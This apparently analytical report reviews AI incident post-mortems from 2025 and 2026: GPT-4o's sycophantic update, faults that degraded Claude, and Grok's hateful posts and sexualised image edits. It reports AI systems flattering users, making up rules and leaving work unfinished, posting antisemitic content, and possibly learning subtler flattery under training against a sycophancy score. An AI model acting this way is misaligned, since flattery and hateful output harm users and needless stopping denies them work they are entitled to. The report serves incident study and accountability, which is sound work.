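OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. Expert testers can be wrong about what other people want, and a company that stopped every release when somebody felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have acted on the testers' unease without abandoning the update, by delaying it long enough to test their concern. For example, it could have given the old and new versions the same bad ideas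 and counted how often each approved.

Willison, reviewing the post-mortem, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the vibe checks. The lack of a sycophancy test looks worse, because one would have given the testers a score to support their judgment. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophancy in 2021, and Anthropic, a rival developer, had built an evaluation for it in 2022. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's own Model Spec already included instructions not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of that work part of the release process.

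OpenAI explained that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This resembles the pharmacy's outdated 5 per cent alarm, and the explanation excuses the gap better in 2024 than in April 2025. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had received a series of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, so the company had some notice that its assumption no longer held.

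### Older warnings and the pressure to grow

OpenAI's two accounts concentrate on what went wrong in April, but later reporting traced the problem further back. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A longer version of their Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained its models on their choices.

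According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions trained heavily in this way showed little improvement in science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. ChatGPT's daily users also rose sharply. Engineers kept relying on the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. This evidence comes largely from unnamed people, but it fits what the Times heard about the April release, when how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of an update's success.

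The version OpenAI restored is further evidence that the problem began before April. It dated from late March, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. The rollback therefore only partly contained the incident. OpenAI was right to remove the most extreme behaviour first, and did so within days, but a flattering model remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

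The combination of changes in April may explain why that update was worse than its predecessor, but it cannot explain why the predecessor was already sycophantic. Leaving out the thumbs signal might have prevented the April incident while leaving OpenAI exposed to similar ones. OpenAI's reliance on users' immediate approval, both to train models and to judge them, better fits the definition of a root cause, as does the lack of an independent check on what that approval was rewarding.

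The harm is harder to trace to the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* reported that in early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, breakdowns and other harm. These cases involve months of use, so the April update, which lasted only a few days, cannot account for most of them. OpenAI and some others also say it is still unclear to what extent chatbots cause such crises.

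### What OpenAI changed

In its May post-mortem, OpenAI promised changes that closely matched the gaps. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let volunteers comment on some updates before release. It would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI had said little about the April update because it expected the effect to be minor, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

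OpenAI later told the Wall Street Journal that it had also adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. In August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the new model's safety tests, reported sycophancy scores. In October, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance. These publications are good evidence that the tests exist, but weaker evidence that a bad score would stop the release of a popular model, which was the decision OpenAI got wrong in April.

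Commercial pressure soon returned. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. That reaction suggests that the A/B test had correctly measured what many people like. OpenAI, which had declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring, declared another over competition in October. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that other AI companies also seemed to be making their chatbots warmer and more personal that autumn.

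In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach and could now benefit from it. OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said publicly that few people still used the model, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had also struggled to contain its potential for harm.

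### Whether later models flatter less

When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. Its own figures show a large improvement. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

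Those results call for some caution because OpenAI trained the models against a sycophancy score before reporting how sycophantic they were. If the score misses subtle flattery, the training may leave it in place and the test may not detect it. *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that training against obvious sycophancy may even teach a model to flatter in ways that people don't notice, which would be more dangerous. It still counts the short-term change as a large improvement.

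Independent measurements are less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every one gave more points in favour of a user's view than against it. This imbalance had grown slightly since 2024, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. The finding is evidence against the idea that the whole industry solved the problem after April 2025. It does not contradict OpenAI's result, because a model could stop calling people geniuses and still give them one-sided arguments.

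*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in longer conversations, using 500 invented scenarios. In each, a second model played a user who sent five messages and adapted the pressure to the replies. A third model graded separately whether the tested model held to the evidence and whether it responded appropriately to the user's feelings. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in. When instructed to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold and dismissive, which is what many users had disliked about GPT-5.

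Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, where they could, kept the ones that another model had failed. Their benchmark therefore shows how models behave under difficult conditions and cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy. They also concluded that no training-stage fix is yet established, since even carefully filtered training data can produce a sycophantic model.

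## Three faults that degraded Claude at once, 2025

OpenAI's flattering update came out of training, but a chatbot can also get worse while its model stays the same, because the developer keeps changing the software that runs the model across many machines. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in that software lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Some users received garbled text or broken code, while others noticed nothing. Nearly everything known about the causes comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025.

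Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, but Anthropic aims for equally good answers from all of them. A change therefore has to work in many configurations, and a fault may appear in only one.

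| Fault | Started | Main fix | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Most probable word dropped | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

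### How a routine change enlarged a small fault

A model's context window is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take into account at once. From 5 August, a routing error sent some ordinary, short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens. Those servers gave worse answers. Anthropic does not explain why servers configured for long texts handled short ones badly.

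At first the error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads requests across servers so that none becomes overloaded. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

The engineers who changed the load balancing had no obvious reason to expect it to affect quality. Moving requests between servers is safe as long as every server answers equally well, and that had stopped being true for Sonnet 4 on 5 August. Nobody knew, because Anthropic was not continuously testing the quality of its live servers' answers. The missing testing is a better candidate for the root cause than the load-balancing change, since any later change in traffic could have had the same effect.

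The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages would probably go there too. Suppose that 1,000 people send ten messages each, and 1 per cent of the 10,000 messages go to the wrong server and get bad answers. If the errors are random, about 96 people receive at least one bad answer, and most of them receive only one. If every conversation stays on the server where it started, ten people receive nothing but bad answers and the other 990 see no problem. The error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, a few people complain bitterly about a problem that most users haven't seen.

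Anthropic reported that about 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, its programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock the misrouted share peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but the rollout to all three services took up to two more weeks.

The second fault was easier to recognise. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own service. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. A few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers received code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

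### The workaround that hid a second fault

To write the next word (strictly, the next token), Claude calculates a probability for each candidate, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, the program first discards unlikely candidates. It goes down the list from the most probable, keeping words until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program should always choose the most probable word.

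In December 2024, engineers found that on TPUs the program occasionally dropped the most probable word when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. The following August, they traced the problem to rounding. Claude's models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps two or three significant digits, but the chip worked natively in a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, could switch some steps to the longer format to save time. As a result, steps that should have identified the same word as most probable were using differently rounded numbers.

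A made-up example in decimals shows how that causes trouble. Claude has to complete the sentence "She put the kettle on to make some…", and one part of the program keeps three decimal places while another keeps two.

| Word | Probability in the first part | Probability in the second part |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.431 | 0.43 |
| soup | 0.136 | 0.14 |
| tea | 0.433 | 0.43 |

The first part ranks tea highest. The second part scores coffee and tea equally and breaks the tie alphabetically, so it ranks coffee highest. If the second part makes the final choice, it drops tea, the most probable word.

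This does little harm, because coffee was nearly as likely. But rounding can also eliminate a clear favourite. Suppose tea has a probability of 0.904. The first part finds that this is the highest value and uses it as the cut-off. The second part has rounded tea's probability to 0.90, which is below the cut-off, so it discards tea.

On 26 August, Anthropic released a rewrite that fixed the rounding problem. The engineers believed they had removed the root cause, so they also took out the December workaround. Claude's most probable word then began to disappear for a different reason.

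The new failures came from approximate top-k, an operation Anthropic used because it finds the most probable words much faster than sorting the whole list exactly. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable words, where they hardly matter. But a compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip handles together). The December workaround had been hiding this fault too, without anyone knowing.

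This was a latent gap, harmless until the release on 26 August exposed it. The engineers had correctly diagnosed a rounding problem, reproduced it in a small test program, and addressed it in their rewrite. But they wrongly assumed that it was the only cause of the symptom. A workaround makes that assumption hard to check because it suppresses the symptom whatever the cause, and so removes the evidence of any undiscovered cause.

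Removing an obsolete workaround is normally good practice. Cook objects that every added device makes a system more complex, and this is as true of old patches as of new safeguards. But the engineers could have made the two changes separately. If they had fixed the rounding, left the workaround in place and recorded how often it was still needed, any count above zero would have pointed to a second cause. Anthropic does not say whether anyone tried this.

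An ordinary test before release might well have missed the compiler fault. The fault came and went with unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before or after and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A test program that reproduced the fault on a TPU gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

The investigation also revealed an outdated assumption, much like the pharmacy's 5 per cent alarm. Anthropic had chosen the approximate method because finding the top words exactly used to be far too slow. When engineers measured the exact method again, they found it was now fast enough, so they switched to it and accepted a small loss of efficiency. If someone had repeated the measurement earlier, Anthropic could have dropped the approximate method before its fault affected anyone.

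### Why finding the causes took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. This was reasonable, given how weak the evidence was. Willison, the software developer who had reviewed OpenAI's post-mortem, observed in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had persisted and become more frequent.

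Anthropic's own tests had not found the faults. Before a release, the company ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, engineers tried the model by hand, and a small "canary" group of users received the change first. Anthropic later conceded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. It added that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault can spoil part of an answer without changing the final score.

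A benchmark could easily miss the routing error. If a test has 500 questions and Claude normally gets 80 per cent of them right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points in either direction. An error that affected 0.8 per cent of the questions and made every affected answer wrong would lower the score by only 0.64 points. The test would need around 16,000 questions to reduce the chance variation to half that size. If 16 per cent of requests were misrouted, but the error spoiled only one in ten of the affected answers that would otherwise have been right, the score would fall by 1.3 points, which is still less than the typical chance variation on the 500-question test.

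A larger benchmark would therefore have been an inefficient way to find the fault, and it would have missed the fault entirely if its questions were not routed the same way as users' requests. It is more efficient to test the serving system directly, for example by giving two servers the same prompt and comparing the probabilities they calculate, which removes most of the variation between questions.

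The overlap between the faults made them harder to diagnose. Engineers usually find a fault by looking for what separates people who have the problem from people who don't. In the last days of August, a Sonnet 4 user on Anthropic's own service could have been affected by any of the three faults, while a user on Amazon Bedrock could have been affected only by the routing error. Haiku 3.5 had a problem that came and went, and Opus 4.1 had one that ended on 28 August. Anyone who pooled these complaints would have found no model, chip or date that they all shared.

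Multiple causes can also make a successful repair look like a failure. When Anthropic fixed the output corruption on 2 September, the routing error was still affecting many Sonnet 4 users. An engineer watching total complaints could easily have concluded that the repair had not worked, undone it, and looked for the cause elsewhere.

Anthropic disclosed the causes in public notices as they emerged. On 29 August, it announced that a rollout of its inference software, which runs the models, had degraded some answers from Opus 4.1. By Willison's count, the problem lasted 56.5 hours. The dates and symptoms match those of the corrupted output, though Anthropic's post-mortem does not connect the two. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), an outage-monitoring service's copy of the notice, records that Anthropic marked the incident as resolved early on 30 August. The routing error peaked the next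 day.

On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in Anthropic's public incident log, listed two further faults as resolved. One had affected Sonnet 4, and the other, the compiler fault, had affected Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the compiler fault, because the problems users had reported with Opus 3 fitted it. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

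Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the exchanges in which Claude had gone wrong. The rules keep strangers from reading millions of people's conversations, and a few weeks of poorer answers would be a weak reason to drop them. But Anthropic could have prepared for such delays by building tools that diagnose faults without exposing conversations. It did not promise to build them until afterwards.

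The slow diagnosis is hardest to excuse after 29 August. Complaints rose sharply that day, the same day engineers changed the load balancing. Nobody connected the two immediately because the company had no clear way to match user reports with its own recent changes. With a dated list of every change, including routine ones, engineers would have considered load balancing among the first possible causes.

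### What Anthropic repaired

Some of the repairs addressed particular faults. Besides switching to the exact method, Anthropic moved several calculations to the 32-bit format and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, which would catch the Thai and Chinese characters but not a request sent to the wrong server.

Anthropic also developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. It promised better tools for investigating users' reports and asked users to keep reporting problems, because specific examples had helped its engineers separate the faults. Continuous tests could have revealed the routing error at any time from 5 August, if they had covered every pool of servers.

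Anthropic also denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load, which was a common suspicion. The faults it described are enough to explain the complaints, and the odd mixture of symptoms fits them better than it fits a deliberate policy of saving money. Outsiders could not verify the denial, however, because only Anthropic can see which version of its software answered a given request.

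### The decline of Claude Code in 2026

Within six months, users were again complaining that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Reason | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits that made the program look frozen | Less capable answers |
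| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster return to old sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | A new model's wordiness | Poorer code |

The first was a deliberate trade-off, not a hidden fault. In internal tests, medium effort had made Claude slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the company had announced the change in a dialog that let people opt out. Most people kept the new default, and many then found Claude less intelligent. Anthropic had misjudged what customers wanted, and it later called the change the wrong trade-off.

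The second change closely resembles the compiler fault. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it took each step. Engineers meant the program to delete the older reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do. The bug also made each request take more computation to process, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

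Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. Staff had trouble reproducing it because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most of their command-line sessions, even when they tested the version that customers had. An internal experiment with message queues further complicated the search. In 2025 a patch had protected users from a fault that nobody knew about, but this time customers still had the bug while the display change hid it from staff. Finding the cause took more than a week.

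The instruction to write less limited Claude's comments between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had revealed no decline. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. The instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to Claude's instructions, much as OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had combined to cause harm a year earlier.

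Anthropic had begun investigating in early March and, as before, had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation. The company had reversed the first change and fixed the second by the time *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on users' anger in mid-April. It introduced the third change two days later.

So the same kinds of gap recurred, but in a different place. Two of the three causes overlapped, the company's tests missed declines that customers had noticed, and an unrelated piece of software hid a bug. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, stressed that the problems lay not in the models but in the harness, the software that surrounds a model and gives it instructions and tools. According to Anthropic, its engineers could confirm at once that the servers were working properly. If so, the remedies of 2025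 may have helped where the company applied them, but they did not protect customers from changes to the product built on top of the models.

The new remedies cover more of that product. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact version customers use, to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce Claude's abilities. It also had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence for automated review, because the engineers already knew which code contained a bug.

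The April account repeated the earlier denial in stronger terms: "We never intentionally degrade our models." Two months later, Anthropic did something close to that. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that the company applied hidden restrictions for the first two days after launching a model called Fable 5. They affected requests for help with building advanced language models, about 0.03 per cent of traffic by Anthropic's estimate. The company ended the practice on 10 June, and its representative Edwin Arbus later called it a mistake. The restrictions were a safety measure, not a way to save money, but they gave users a reason to suspect that Anthropic had done it on purpose the next time Claude's answers got worse.

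That suspicion surfaced in November 2026, when users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. Arbus denied it and suggested that Claude sometimes made up rules for itself during long tasks and then followed them too strictly. This time the company's own tests had measured a problem. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, its model Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63 per cent of sessions. In 6 to 13 per cent of medium and hard programming test sessions, it left work unfinished that it could have completed, compared with 4 per cent for the earlier Fable 5.1. Arbus asked people with unfinished tasks to send their session identifiers so that engineers could trace what had happened.

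## Grok's offensive posts and their repetition, 2025

Failures of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were easy to confirm because Grok gives many of its answers in public, whereas Anthropic needed weeks to confirm that Claude had got worse. Anyone on X, Musk's social network, can tag @grok in a post and receive a reply that others can read. In 2025 those replies caused three scandals in under five months, and each time xAI named a single cause.

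When users asked Grok in February who spread the most misinformation on X, its visible chain of thought referred to an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Musk and Trump were promoting this unfounded claim at the time. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a reply in which Grok was asked about a baseball pitcher's pay but never mentioned baseball. In July, Grok made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler".

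| Start (Pacific time) | Duration | Change | Cause xAI named |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 23 February | Not published; reversed once users pointed it out | Instruction to ignore certain critical sources | One employee, who had asked nobody |
| 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. | A few hours of posts | Instruction to give a specific response on a political topic | An "unauthorized modification" |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | 16 hours | Software update that added retired instructions | Old code |

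Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, gave the February explanation (Fortune, 2025). The details for May come from xAI's statement and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and those for July from a post-mortem covered in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In mid-May Grok also expressed scepticism about how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. This may have been a fourth event, as The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the modification behind the other May posts was responsible.

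### How a few sentences can alter every answer

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer's software places before a user's messages. Grok receives the system prompt, the post it has to answer and the rest of the thread as one long text. All of this text affects each word Grok chooses, so a sentence in the system prompt can influence every reply, whatever the subject. Developers also train their models to follow system prompts closely. They can therefore change a chatbot quickly and cheaply by editing the prompt, without retraining the model, but a bad edit reaches all users just as quickly.

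The New York Times measured the effect of different prompts by asking Grok the same questions under each. According to The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, which suggests that a prompt can shift what a model learned in training without replacing it.

The effect of an instruction also depends on what users write. After the July posts, xAI removed parts of the prompt in turn and singled out three lines, which Willison quotes. They instructed Grok to speak bluntly and not fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Reflecting the user's tone does no harm when the question is polite, but it encourages a hateful reply to a hateful post. Grok then reads that reply as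 part of the thread before it answers again.

A quick trial can easily miss such a fault. Suppose one post in 1,000 is hostile enough to draw a hateful reply, and an engineer tests the new instructions on 200 random posts. The chance that none of them would draw one is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. If Grok then answers 100,000 posts a day, about 100 of its replies will be hateful, and the number will rise once people discover how to provoke them.

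### How the changes reached the public

A company can catch a bad change by having a second person review it, testing it, or releasing it first to a small share of users, but none of these checks can catch a change that bypasses it. Babuschkin's account of February suggests that one employee could alter the live prompt alone. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had a review process by May, but whoever made the change got around it. Quick, informal edits were hard to defend for a bot that posted in public, though they may be reasonable for a prototype. They were even harder to defend after the February incident showed what one person's edit could do. Software teams routinely set up their systems so that nobody can release code without a colleague's approval.

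xAI said that it normally tested each new model alone and then tested the whole system, including the system prompt, against the range of people who use X. But the update of 7 July changed software upstream of the bot, and that software then added "deprecated" instructions, which xAI had retired but not deleted, to Grok's prompt. Someone checking the official prompt that night could have found nothing wrong, because Grok was receiving a different one.

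Leaving retired text in a program is a common lapse, but here it created a hidden weakness. The update that activated the text may have looked like routine maintenance. Only a post-update test of the full text sent to the model, using hostile threads, would likely have revealed the problem. xAI did not say whether it ran such a test, or describe trying the update on a small share of replies first. It later replayed the worst threads to confirm the repair, so the test was practical, although the right threads were easier to choose after the scandal.

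### What the promises of May could have prevented

After the May posts, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Grok made offensive posts again in July, less than two months after xAI promised these safeguards.

Publishing the prompts could not have exposed the retired lines because, as Willison pointed out, the published prompts did not include them. But it did give a separate warning. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added published instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Outsiders could see the change and complain about it, but could not stop it. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on the new wording more than seven hours before xAI switched the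 bot off on 8 July.

Mandatory review could have prevented the July posts only if it covered software as well as prompts and showed the reviewer the final text that Grok would receive. A review limited to edits to the prompt file would have missed the software update. It would also have done little about the "politically incorrect" line if the company's leaders wanted it.

Monitoring could not have prevented the first posts, but it should have shortened the episode. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating, yet it left the bot running until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. Turning off a reply bot for an afternoon does little harm, so the company could have done that first and looked for the cause afterwards. It has not said whether the people watching Grok had the authority to turn it off.

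### A repeated cause and a new trigger

In May, as in February, someone changed Grok's live prompt without effective approval. xAI had responded to the February change by removing the added instruction, which did not prevent someone from adding another.

The July incident differed from the earlier ones because nobody has suggested that the software update was unauthorised. The trigger was new, but it and the earlier changes all got through because xAI did not reliably check how Grok would behave under its exact instructions before everyone on X could use it. The July posts could still have happened even if xAI had kept all its May promises, because two of the three were about people editing prompts.

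Recurrence is good evidence that a repair missed a cause, but it does not identify the cause. It also does not prove that a company is unusually careless, because a company that changes its product often will have more failures even if each change is no more likely to go wrong. But all three failures involved text added ahead of users' posts, which was a strong reason to examine everything that could add such text.

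Another trigger appeared within days. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" joke. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison recorded that xAI responded by editing the prompt again. Nobody had inserted a bad instruction this time. Asking Grok 4 both questions a few times before the launch would probably have revealed the problem.

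### One employee, or one piece of old code

Babuschkin said that the person behind the February change had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Even if true, this does not explain why one employee could change Grok's answers for everybody. Although the edit passes the but-for test, it is a poor root cause because dismissing that employee would not have stopped anyone else from making a similar change. In May somebody, possibly the same employee, made another unapproved change.

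The explanation for July is better supported. The "politically incorrect" line had been in the published prompt since the weekend, but the worst posts came after the update on Monday night. If the line had been enough to cause the outburst, it might have come sooner. xAI also says that no other service using Grok was affected.

Still, the old code cannot be the whole explanation, because none of the retired lines mentioned Jews or Hitler. That content had to come from the model or from users' posts. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt, because he believed a small change of wording could not make other companies' models produce Nazi content. He offered no test of that claim. A fair test would give several models the same instructions and threads. Musk's remarks partly support Bicking. On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".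 Three days later, according to Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model. xAI, however, had said that the cause was independent of that model. The offensive posts probably required both the retired lines and a model that would act on them in this way.

The retired lines also resembled what xAI was openly asking for. Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. In June he had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, and many of the replies were false, as Czopek reports. The retired text described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and unwilling to defer blindly to mainstream authority. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* includes the same wording from the prompt the company published in May. The old code therefore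 revived a tone that xAI had officially used two months earlier.

According to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*, X deleted the published "politically incorrect" line late on 8 July, although xAI's post-mortem did not list the line among the causes. The Decoder found that Grok 4's prompt again permitted politically incorrect statements if they were well supported. An irreverent chatbot is a legitimate product, but encouraging it to offend makes it more likely to post something hateful. That choice made thorough testing with hostile users more important, and the lack of such testing is a better candidate for the root cause than the employee or the old code.

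### What an independent review would have to establish

Almost everything known about what happened inside xAI comes from the company itself. It has not identified who made the February and May changes. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved in the February change, but outsiders cannot check that, or find out whether anyone asked for the May change. xAI also withheld the exact wording of the May instruction. Grok gave users a version of it, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions may be invented.

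To explain the July posts, a reviewer would need to know whether the promised safeguards were in place by then, whether anyone tested the update, and how often each retired line produced hateful replies with and without the published line. Answering the last question would require the version of Grok then in use, the original threads and xAI's experimental results. The answers to the first two should be in the company's logs, if they still exist. In January 2026, because of a different failure, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of that year (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*).

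### The image tool and its regulators, 2026

On 23 and 24 December 2025, X added a button that let people use Grok to edit any picture on the site, including pictures of strangers. Users soon made sexualised images of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children.

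*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, examines how the companies assessed the tool before releasing it. X had written a privacy assessment for an older image model, but did not add the model released in July 2025 until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @grok account, which it considered merely another way to reach existing functions. The Office disagreed, because @grok posts its pictures where anyone in the thread can see them. xAI had also rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. As in July, the company had examined the parts but had not properly examined the combination it released to the public.

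The response was slow again. X started its crisis protocol on 28 December, but the main technical blocks followed only on 8 and 14 January. X later wrote that the incident showed its protocol was effective, a claim the Office rejected. In January, after X announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues. According to Dagens' *Reuters finds Grok still creates sexualised images despite curbs*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate was due to a fix or to chance.

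xAI and X disputed the Canadian findings and refused to suspend the image tool, but they agreed to annual audits by an independent third party. Those audits will cover safeguards against sexualised images, so they may not reach the prompts and software behind the 2025 posts. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* also reported a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer, who claims that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok.

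The British and European investigations of X bear more directly on release controls. On 12 January, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, began investigating several issues, including whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Two weeks later, the European Commission began examining whether X had submitted the required assessment before launching Grok's functions in the EU (Jahangir, 2026, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*). By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued a provisional decision. In December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described the Commission's case as a test of whether Europe would enforce its existing rules.

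## Claude models that entered real companies' systems during tests, 2026

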